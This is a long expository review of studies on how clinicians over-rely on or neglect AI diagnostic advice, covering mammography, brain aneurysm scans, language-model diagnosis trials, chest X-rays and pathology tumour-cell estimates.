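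The 60-percentage-point gap in the inexperienced readers' accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The size of each is unknown because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram and never rated the images unaided. Even with correct suggestions, the inexperienced readers matched the reference standard only about 80% of the time, so their unaided accuracy was probably below that.

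The radiologists may have been reasonable to follow the tool, since the ten suggestions they had just seen were all correct. Following it became a bad policy during the next 40 mammograms, when it was right only 70% of the time, but the radiologists had no way of knowing that figure.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30% of a tool's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the advice without an explanation before making their own decision, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%. The rate was 41.7% in the least experienced pair and 30.0% in the most experienced. With only two radiologists at each level, individual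 habits could easily explain the difference.

### False marks on brain scans

Wrong advice is easier to study when the same clinicians also read the same images without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used this design with nine radiologists and 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial detection tool and once without, at least four weeks apart.

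The researchers searched the records of a radiology practice that routinely used the software and selected ten scans on which it had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, usually a looping vessel or a small natural widening where an artery branches. On the other ten scans, the tool had marked only real aneurysms. Two senior neuroradiologists set the reference standard by agreement. A catheter examination, which is more reliable, was available for only one patient.

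Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five correct marks to build trust in the tool. They also told the readers to look at the tool's marks before examining the original images. The readers then rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (aneurysm certainly present).

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
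| False marks: site rated "certainly absent", without → with tool | 19 → 7 of 30 | 18 → 14 of 30 | 19 → 19 of 30 |
| False marks: follow-up MRI recommended, without → with tool | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Share of real aneurysms found, without → with tool | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity per patient, without → with tool | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

The inexperienced readers, residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology, usually recognised the harmless vessels when reading alone but became much less sure when shown a false mark (p = 0.002). The moderately experienced readers' confidence changed slightly, though not significantly, and the very experienced readers' confidence didn't change.

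The same tool also helped the residents. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three residents had 36 chances to find one. They found 25 without the tool and all 36 with it, but with the tool they also recommended 12 more MRI scans for healthy vessels. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff on this set of scans, but it would look much worse in ordinary practice, where aneurysms are rare and false marks are common.

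The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment coped better with wrong advice than those in the mammography experiment appeared to. One likely reason is that the mammography figures lack a baseline. Another is that a neuroradiologist can check a mark by following the vessel through neighbouring slices, whereas a mammogram offers no equally direct way to decide between two adjacent BI-RADS categories. But the 30 ratings per group in the aneurysm experiment came from only three readers looking at the same ten sites, so they provide little evidence about very experienced radiologists in general.

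### When the tool stays silent

All 20 scans in the aneurysm experiment had at least one mark, and Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the tool misses an aneurysm. Their readers' comments give some reason for concern. Many assumed that commercial software must be tuned to miss very little, and they were not very worried about what it might overlook. Some said that having the software's results encouraged complacency.

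Sánchez summarises an eye-tracking experiment that found omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Because the readers saw the same cases in both conditions, the comparison supports the conclusion that the absence of a prompt led them to miss cancers they could otherwise have found.

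The readers' eye movements suggest how this happened. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and for less time at the cancers the tool missed. This looks more like complacency than like weighing the evidence and deciding the tool was right. If so, telling readers to be sceptical of the tool's conclusions may not help much, because the tool displayed no conclusion on these images.

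The tool in the earlier screening example missed 6 of 60 cancers. If its users behaved like these ten readers, they would find about four of the six without the tool and about two with it. The size of this loss is uncertain because the experiment's test set was small and contained unusually many tool errors. The tool's correct marks could also help a screening programme find more additional cancers than the tool's misses cause readers to overlook, as the higher sensitivity in the MASAI trial suggests.

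### Physicians trained in AI use

Language models can get a whole diagnosis wrong and still give reasons for it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol of a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians who used such advice. The trial was later published in *NEJM AI*. All the participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

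Forty-four physicians took part between June and August 2025, in two groups of 22. They had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients. Both groups could consult conventional medical resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six vignettes.

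The physicians could ignore the recommendations. About 70% in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant belonged to, scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

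| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect performance on the other three, the adjusted loss in reasoning score was about 28 points on the vignettes with faulty advice. Some physicians didn't read the advice, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

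The trial shows that wrong advice can still do a lot of damage after physicians have had 20 hours of AI training, including practice in critical evaluation. It doesn't show that the training was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. They might have done even worse without it.

There was also no group without advice. On the three faulty vignettes, one group had good advice available and the other had bad advice, so the gap between them combines two effects. Some physicians in the second group may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the bad advice. Others may have been unable to solve the case on their own and lacked the correct answer that the first group could read. Only the physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis were misled in the sense of a negative consultation.

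### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection in a reply to the trial. They argue that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which would also occur if the information came from a human colleague. If they are right, the trial measured how far wrong information can mislead physicians, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for the result.

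The objection seems right about the trial's design. The two groups differed in whether the advice was correct, but both knew it came from a language model, so comparing them can't show what the machine's involvement contributed. The physicians accepted the errors even though they had been taught to question language models, but people can also miss a mistake in a textbook after a lesson in critical reading.

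To separate the two readings, researchers would have to give physicians identical wrong advice, vary only its stated source, and include a group that receives no advice. Suppose physicians misdiagnose 20% of cases alone, 45% after wrong advice attributed to a colleague, and 55% after the same advice attributed to an AI system. Of the 35-point rise in errors, 25 points would be the effect of the wrong information and 10 points the extra effect of attributing it to a machine. If the error rate were 45% with either source, the experiment would show no sign of automation bias in the strict sense.

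Such an experiment should also include correct advice. If physicians follow an AI system more than a colleague whether the advice is right or wrong, they have a general preference for machine advice. If they do so only when the advice is wrong, something about the machine may make errors harder to notice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a similar design in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two.

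Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers attributed it to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, in half of the study's conditions and to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist, in the other half. Each physician saw only one of the two labels. The researchers described both sources as performing on par with experts in the field so that physicians would not assume one was more accurate.

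The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy for either the radiologists (p = 0.183) or the other physicians (p = 0.081). But the radiologists performed 40.1% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no less likely to follow it.

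These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they don't prove that the source of the advice is irrelevant. The radiologists made only 276 decisions about wrong advice and the other physicians 254, and each total was split between the two labels. An experiment of that size could miss a moderate difference, and the result for the non-radiologists was not far from significance. Again, no group worked without advice, so the figures don't show how much either kind of wrong advice changed what physicians would have done alone.

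Gaube and colleagues also concluded that some physicians were consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but each physician received wrong advice in only two cases, which is too few to identify a lasting trait. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both, which implies that they accepted about half of all the wrong advice. If every radiologist had been equally likely to accept each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both by chance. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both, while the same calculation gives 39% and 14%. All four observed percentages are only slightly higher than those expected by chance.

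The particular case probably mattered more. Wrong advice did the most damage on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A physician who doesn't know to look there has no evidence against the advice, so following it is an ordinary failure of knowledge, even if the advice comes from a machine.

Two later label experiments do not settle the matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* again compared AI and human labels, but all the advice was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as AI and came with marks on the image, and this time they rated AI advice more highly than human advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants instead judged the same kind of advice more reliable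 when they believed a human had written it. That study measured opinions, not diagnoses, and the 2021 experiment had already shown that opinions of advice may be a poor guide to the diagnoses people make with it.

Wrong advice from a machine can do more harm in a hospital than equally persuasive wrong advice from a colleague. A physician usually asks a colleague about only a few difficult patients, after examining them, and can question the answer. A tool may give its opinion on every patient before the physician has formed one, so a physician who is equally susceptible to both has many more chances to be misled by the tool. Hospitals therefore need to know how much wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy compared with working alone, whatever the correct psychological term for the effect.

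### From planted errors to ordinary practice

The experiments contain far more wrong advice than researchers would expect from a good tool in daily use.

| Experiment | Share of advice wrong | Where the errors came from | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Researchers, posing as a tool | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 scans | A commercial tool's own false marks | Yes |
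| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes, in one group | Researchers' changes to GPT-4o's advice | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | Human experts | No |
| Pesapane's experiment, in AuntMinnieEurope | 30% of mammograms | Researchers' changes to a tool's advice | Yes |

A lower error rate limits total harm. If clinicians accept 40% of wrong advice, a tool that is wrong in 30 of 100 cases will lead them to adopt 12 wrong answers. With a tool that is wrong in 3 of 100 cases, they will adopt about one. They might trust this tool more because its errors are rare, but even if they accepted all its wrong advice, they would adopt only three wrong answers.

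Clinicians could still be less likely to catch a given error in practice. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every few cases may begin to distrust the tool, while a clinician who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has little reason to. Kim and colleagues also note that their readers were explicitly told to look for aneurysms, so they probably examined the scans more thoroughly than they would on a busy day. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted the next one. That experiment took place in a single session, though, which is very different from using a reliable tool for months.

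However, false flags may make up a larger share of flags in screening than in these experiments. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm, and a tool with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Only about 10% of the scans it flagged would contain an aneurysm. (The paper gives 11.3%, which is the ratio of true flags to false ones.) In the experiment, the tool had correctly identified a finding in half the marked scans.

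So radiologists in practice might learn to dismiss flags, and the residents' strong response to false marks could fade after a few months of using the tool. But radiologists would seldom learn of the tool's misses. Experiments may therefore overestimate commission errors in screening and underestimate omission errors, although no study here has followed the same clinicians long enough to test this.

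Planted errors also affect different patients from real errors. When researchers alter the advice on a case that clinicians can normally solve, each accepted error replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. A real tool may tend to fail on scans that people also find difficult. Clinicians would find such errors harder to spot, but accepting them would reduce accuracy less, because many clinicians would have been wrong anyway. The aneurysm experiment avoids part of this problem by using a tool's actual mistakes, so it deserves more weight than a study with nine readers otherwise would.

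Finally, none of these experiments involved a patient who could be harmed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in patient care in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments directly. They trained a program to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

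The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. The result is encouraging, but we would also expect similar notes if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians. For ethical reasons, nobody planted errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial can't show what the physicians would have written when it was wrong.

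## Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance is easy to overlook in practice, and its causes are hard to tell apart. When a clinician dismisses a tool's correct diagnosis, the result can look like an ordinary human error, because the final report need not mention the tool. Accepting a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may lead someone to ask later where the mistake came from.

A clinician may stop trusting a tool after seeing it make an obvious mistake, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues called "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Clinicians who get frequent false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm. Advice may arrive after the clinician has decided, or address a question the clinician didn't find difficult. A clinician who considers the advice may give too much weight to their own first opinion. These causes need different remedies, since reducing false alarms doesn't help a clinician who gets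 the advice too late.

### One recall with several explanations

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a case from the breast-imaging department of a large US teaching hospital. A spot on a mammogram worried a radiologist, who called the woman back for more images although the department's detection tool had not marked it. A week later another radiologist, Dr. L, read the new images and judged the spot benign. If Dr. L was right, the tool had been right too, and the first radiologist had rejected correct advice.

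Any of the causes could explain that decision. The first radiologist may have recently seen the tool miss a cancer, or may have dismissed so many of its harmless marks that they gave its output little weight. Radiologists in the department had to form their own judgement before viewing the tool's results, so this one may already have decided on a recall. Or the radiologist may have thought carefully about the missing mark and still trusted their own judgement too much.

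The recall may also have been sensible. Suppose the radiologist put the chance of cancer at 10% and lowered it to 5% after seeing that the tool had marked nothing. Most radiologists would still want more images at 5%, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra appointment. This radiologist would have used the advice properly, but the recall would look exactly like a rejection of it. Dr. I, another member of the department, similarly said that the lack of a mark could not justify cancelling a biopsy of something that looked concerning.

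Researchers can separate the causes only by comparing many decisions under different conditions.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Distrust after a visible error | Show some clinicians an obvious error first, then give everyone the same correct advice |
| Too many false alarms | Vary the share of false alarms before the same set of test cases |
| Late advice | Show the same advice before or after the clinician commits to a decision |
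| Advice that adds nothing | Compare cases the clinician finds easy with cases the clinician finds hard |
| Too much weight on a first opinion | Ask for a probability before and after the advice, and compare the change with what the evidence supports |

### Testing radiologists against Bayes' rule

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how clinicians weigh a tool's output against their own opinion. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The tool was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that gives the probability of each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities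 of the heart and central chest.

The radiologists read X-rays with and without the tool's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some read each patient's X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Others gave an opinion without the tool and later reassessed the patient with it. For each finding, the radiologists stated a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

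CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the tool's by 18.3%, so they paid attention to it. But the predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

General distrust of the tool is unlikely to explain the rejections. Before starting, participants saw evidence of its performance and 50 example patients with its output, and only 16% considered it inaccurate in a survey at the end. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

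Gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the radiologist had been unsure without them, and when the tool gave a very low probability of disease. They did harm when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong, and when the tool gave a mid-range probability.

Those losses are informative because of Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The tool then gives an output that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. That factor of four is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 1 to 1, so the radiologist should now put the chance at 50%.

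To measure departures from the rule, Agarwal and colleagues added a weight to each source of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the tool's output) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what they already know. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologist in the example ends at about 30% instead of 50%. The researchers call this pattern *automation neglect*, the reverse of automation bias.

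Automation neglect alone can't explain why the tool sometimes made radiologists worse. Someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct probability. Someone who followed Bayes' rule with accurate beliefs would also not get worse on average in any range of the tool's output. The radiologists did get worse in the middle range, so they must have made another mistake.

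The participants' mistake was to treat the tool's evidence as independent of their own. The radiologist and the tool look at the same X-ray. If the radiologist has already taken a faint shadow into account, and the tool's number reflects the same shadow, the number adds less than it seems to. The radiologist should weigh the number by what it adds to their own reading. The participants responded as if it meant as much as it would for a patient they knew nothing about.

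Treating the radiologist's and the tool's estimates as independent can even move the radiologist in the wrong direction. In a constructed example, 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist gives one patient a 50% chance of having it, and the tool gives 30%. Taken alone, the tool's 30% looks like evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, because it is well above 10%. But suppose only 40% of patients had the finding in past cases where the radiologist said 50% and the tool said 30%. The radiologist should then lower the estimate to 40%. Treating the two estimates as independent would instead raise it to 79% if both get full weight, or to 59% with the weights from the experiment.

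In this example, persuading the radiologist to give the tool more weight would make the answer worse, moving it from 59% towards 79%. It would be better to advise radiologists to treat a middling number from the tool as mild disagreement when their own estimate is higher.

The researchers checked this explanation by grouping readings by the effect that assuming independence should have. In the table, error is the distance between the stated probability and the reference standard of 0 or 1, and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

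| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Change in error with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The radiologists improved and got worse where the explanation predicted they would. The explanation is still an interpretation, because the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis and they leave open whether radiologists reason badly about probabilities or misunderstand how the tool works. The estimated weights varied from person to person, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the tool.

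The radiologists' opinions also contained information that the tool's predictions lacked. The tool alone was more accurate than 78% of participants, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' opinions would have been more accurate than 86%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that until radiologists can combine the two properly, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the tool.

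### Physicians who score below the model

The best-known sign of under-reliance on language models comes from a trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose. According to eWeek, 26 were attending physicians and 24 were residents, in two groups of 25. One group could consult a language model, while the other had only conventional resources.

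Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored higher than both the physicians with access and those without. It scored 16 percentage points higher than those without access (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Physicians who have access to a model but score below it may have rejected its correct suggestions. They may also have asked a vague question and received a vague answer, left part of a good answer out of their own, or not consulted the model on a difficult case. Final scores alone don't show which of these happened.

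A later trial had the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, tested students on diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case with the model and 287 seconds without it. They may have spent the extra time checking and improving the model's suggestions, although the timings alone can't show that.

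ALLIANCE, a trial of the language model Prof. Valmed, found a large saving in time but no gain in accuracy. Johannes Knitza and colleagues have released the results as a preprint without peer review. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked through three cases adapted from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, which was certified for medical use in the European Union in March 2025. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah. The figures for the physicians' accuracy before they received any help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

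| | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians with other resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% | Not applicable |
| Leading diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | Not reported |

The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. As in the 2023 trial, access to a model did not raise accuracy. But under-reliance can't explain why average accuracy didn't improve here, because Prof. Valmed's leading diagnosis was wrong two-thirds of the time. Physicians who adopted it every time would have scored about 33%, which is what the physicians actually scored.

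This is consistent with the investigators' own analysis, in which they found substantial over-reliance on the advice and little under-reliance, according to MedPage Today. When physicians used the software, their average confidence rose 18 percentage points, from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose 11 points, from 22% to 33%.

The finding of little under-reliance should be treated with some caution. If the software was as accurate when the participants used it as it was alone, each physician saw about one correct leading diagnosis in three cases, and some had probably thought of it already, which left few opportunities to reject correct advice. The analysis was also exploratory, all three diseases are uncommon, and only about a quarter of the participants specialised in rheumatology.

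### Three departments with similar tools

All of these experiments used past or written cases. Lebovitz and colleagues instead spent ten months in a hospital, beginning in January 2019, and watched 40 radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each used a different tool, to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, which differed from that opinion in most of the observed cases.

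Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final judgements. When the tool marked a spot they had not noticed, they enlarged it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One of them, Dr. T, was puzzled by three unexpected marks. After examining each, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Another, Dr. F, rejected two marks after recognising both as normal pieces of bone.

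The breast radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. One said that she "blew off" many of the results. Each radiologist typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and averaged less than three minutes per case. Several considered the tool an extra step in an already busy routine.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the departments to the lung radiologists' habit of investigating the tool's results, which took extra time. But the lung radiologists may have kept up this habit because the tool helped with their hardest task. They worried most about overlooking a small nodule, and the tool marked possible nodules. The breast radiologists also worried about missing things, but they found it harder to decide whether a visible abnormality was cancer, and a mark on the image did little to help them decide. Dr. H complained that the tool marked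 an area but she had to work out what it meant.

Radiologists in the bone-age department had been keen to use their tool, partly because they considered the task simple. They compared an X-ray of a child's hand with reference images and chose the closest age. But when the tool gave a different age, they couldn't tell which bones had influenced it, and some wondered whether they or the tool had made the mistake. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments tended either to ignore the tools or to accept their results without much thought. The lack of an explanation could therefore lead to under-reliance or over-reliance.

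Late advice was a problem even for radiologists who wanted it. When a technical fault delayed the lung tool's results, Dr. V contacted the technician, worked on another patient while she waited, and finally wrote her report without them. A log of software use would show only that she had not used the tool.

The field study can't show how often any department rejected correct advice, because the hospital seldom learned whether the radiologist or the tool had been right. The lung radiologists felt more certain after checking the tool's results, but nobody measured whether they became more accurate. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the tool's marks, because many fell on harmless scars and calcium deposits that hadn't changed for years.

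### False alarms in mammography and sepsis care

Mammography has a long history of such marks. Brady and colleagues describe the older computer-aided detection systems as useful but unable to learn and adapt over time, so these systems kept marking the same sort of harmless tissue until their developers changed them. The breast tool in the field study used newer methods, but its users had also spent years reviewing marks they considered useless. Dr. B acknowledged that the tool was better than she was at spotting tiny calcium deposits, but said many of the deposits it marked didn't matter.

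Radiologists may rarely see the benefit of such a tool. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms a day, and 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer. The radiologist finds three-quarters of the cancers unaided, and the tool marks half of the rest. The tool will then mark a cancer the radiologist missed about once every 13 working days. If it also puts one false mark on each mammogram, the radiologist will correctly dismiss about 1,300 marks in that time.

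Sepsis warnings create a similar problem, with less time to correct a mistake. Only 12% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were correct, so staff who dismissed 100 typical alerts would be right in 88 cases, but the other 12 might include a patient who needed immediate treatment. The 12% figure measures the software's accuracy and doesn't show how often staff dismissed correct alerts, or why.

Even a count of dismissed correct alerts could exaggerate the harm, because an alert adds nothing if the physician has already recognised the infection and started treatment. Suppose that 12 of 100 alerts correctly identify a patient with sepsis, and that physicians are already treating 8 of those patients. Dismissing all 100 alerts would then delay care for at most 4 patients. A hospital would report 100 cases of under-reliance if it counted every dismissal, or 12 if it counted only dismissals of correct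 alerts. To identify the 4, it would need to know what staff already suspected when each alert appeared.

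## Time pressure, experience and liability

A clinician may treat the same advice differently when short of time, new to the job or worried about a lawsuit. In pathology, the evidence on time and experience comes largely from an online experiment that Emely Rosbach and colleagues analysed in several papers. The evidence on liability comes from a simulated diagnosis trial and experiments in which members of the public judged invented malpractice cases. None of these studies took place in patient care.

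### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, because healthy cells dilute the mutation. If every tumour cell carries a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, a sample with 40% tumour cells has the mutation in 20% of the copies, while a sample with 10% has it in only 5%, which the test may miss. A pathologist who overestimates the percentage may approve a sample with too few tumour cells, and the resulting false negative may lead to the wrong treatment. Underestimates can also mislead, but they usually do less harm.

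Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye because counting cells takes too long. The estimate is easy to get wrong because the percentage depends on the number of tumour cells, not the area they cover, and cell types vary greatly in size.

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage on 20 images of breast or bowel tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a tool. For half of the images in each session, a bar on the screen counted down ten seconds. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended.

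The tool was a working cell detector that the researchers had trained on one of their three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. Besides its percentage, it showed an example of each cell type and could put coloured dots on the cells it had counted.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
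| Average error, with the tool | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The tool made the estimates significantly more accurate overall, but 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%) were negative consultations, in which an expert gave up a correct judgement after seeing the tool's figure. The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard. For example, if the reference standard was 20%, an expert who moved from 15% to 30% after seeing the tool's figure of 35% had given up a correct judgement.

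Experts followed correct advice across the 25% line in only 29 cases. So although the tool reduced the average error, it moved nine more estimates to the wrong side of the line than to the right side. A laboratory that only needed to know whether a sample was strong enough for sequencing might not have benefited from it.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that negative consultations were no more common with a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). In these cases, experts also relied more on the tool under the limit, averaging 0.65 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 without it.

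The 8.4-point difference in average size could easily be due to chance, because each average is based on 19 mistakes that varied widely, and the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The equal counts are also too small to rule out a moderate effect on how often mistakes occurred.

Whether larger errors matter depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate. If the true figure is 20%, estimates of 30% and 50% lead to the same wrong decision about sequencing. But the larger error does more damage when the laboratory uses the estimate to calculate how many copies of a gene the tumour cells carry.

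A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. A busy pathologist can hurry through an easy slide to save time for a hard one, but the countdown allowed ten seconds for each slide. Research in other fields has found that time pressure can increase or reduce reliance on automated advice.

### How strongly the tool's number pulls

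*Anchoring* occurs when a number someone has already seen shifts their later estimate towards it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. A diagnostic tool's estimate is relevant, so a pathologist who moves towards it may be using evidence sensibly. This becomes a problem when the pathologist gives the estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies.

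To measure the pull, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the assisted estimate from the expert's first estimate and the tool's figure:

assisted estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × tool's estimate

The formula gives the expert and the tool similar weights, and raising the tool's figure by 10 points would raise the predicted assisted estimate by 4.4 points. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the tool without a time limit, and 0.50 and 0.48 with one. A separate comparison of each expert's average reliance also found a significant increase under the limit, from 0.48 to 0.54 on the normalised scale.

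These weights probably overstate the tool's influence, because no group made the second set of estimates without it. Suppose the true figure and the tool's estimate are both 40%, and an expert first says 60%. Two weeks later the expert looks at the image afresh, ignores the tool and says 45%. The calculation would still show that the expert had moved three-quarters of the way towards the tool's estimate. For the same reason, some of the 38 negative consultations may have been ordinary inconsistency between sessions.

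The comparison between good and bad advice has a similar weakness. The tool's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that experts discounted poor advice but still gave it some weight. But in the first group, the expert always started further from the truth than the tool, and a fresh look alone would tend to move many of those estimates closer to both the truth and the tool's estimate. The second group contains more cases in which the expert started out nearly right and had less to correct.

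The time-limit result is harder to explain this way, because both halves of the experiment had the same two-week gap. Time pressure probably did increase reliance on the tool, but only modestly. Whether that is bad depends on the tool. In this experiment, average accuracy with the tool hardly changed under the limit, while unaided accuracy fell by nearly two points.

### Experience and confidence

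More experienced participants relied on the tool less, in line with the mammography experiment in which senior radiologists resisted wrong categories better than junior ones. Rosbach and colleagues divided the experts into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15. In their model, reliance on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.06 lower with each step up, a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, but only two participants were in the lowest band.

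Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. The researchers acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also ignore accurate advice, and their model doesn't separate good advice from bad.

Experts who were more confident about an image when working alone relied slightly less on the tool when they saw that image again, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Experts who were more confident in their assisted estimate had relied more on the tool, by 0.08 for each point.

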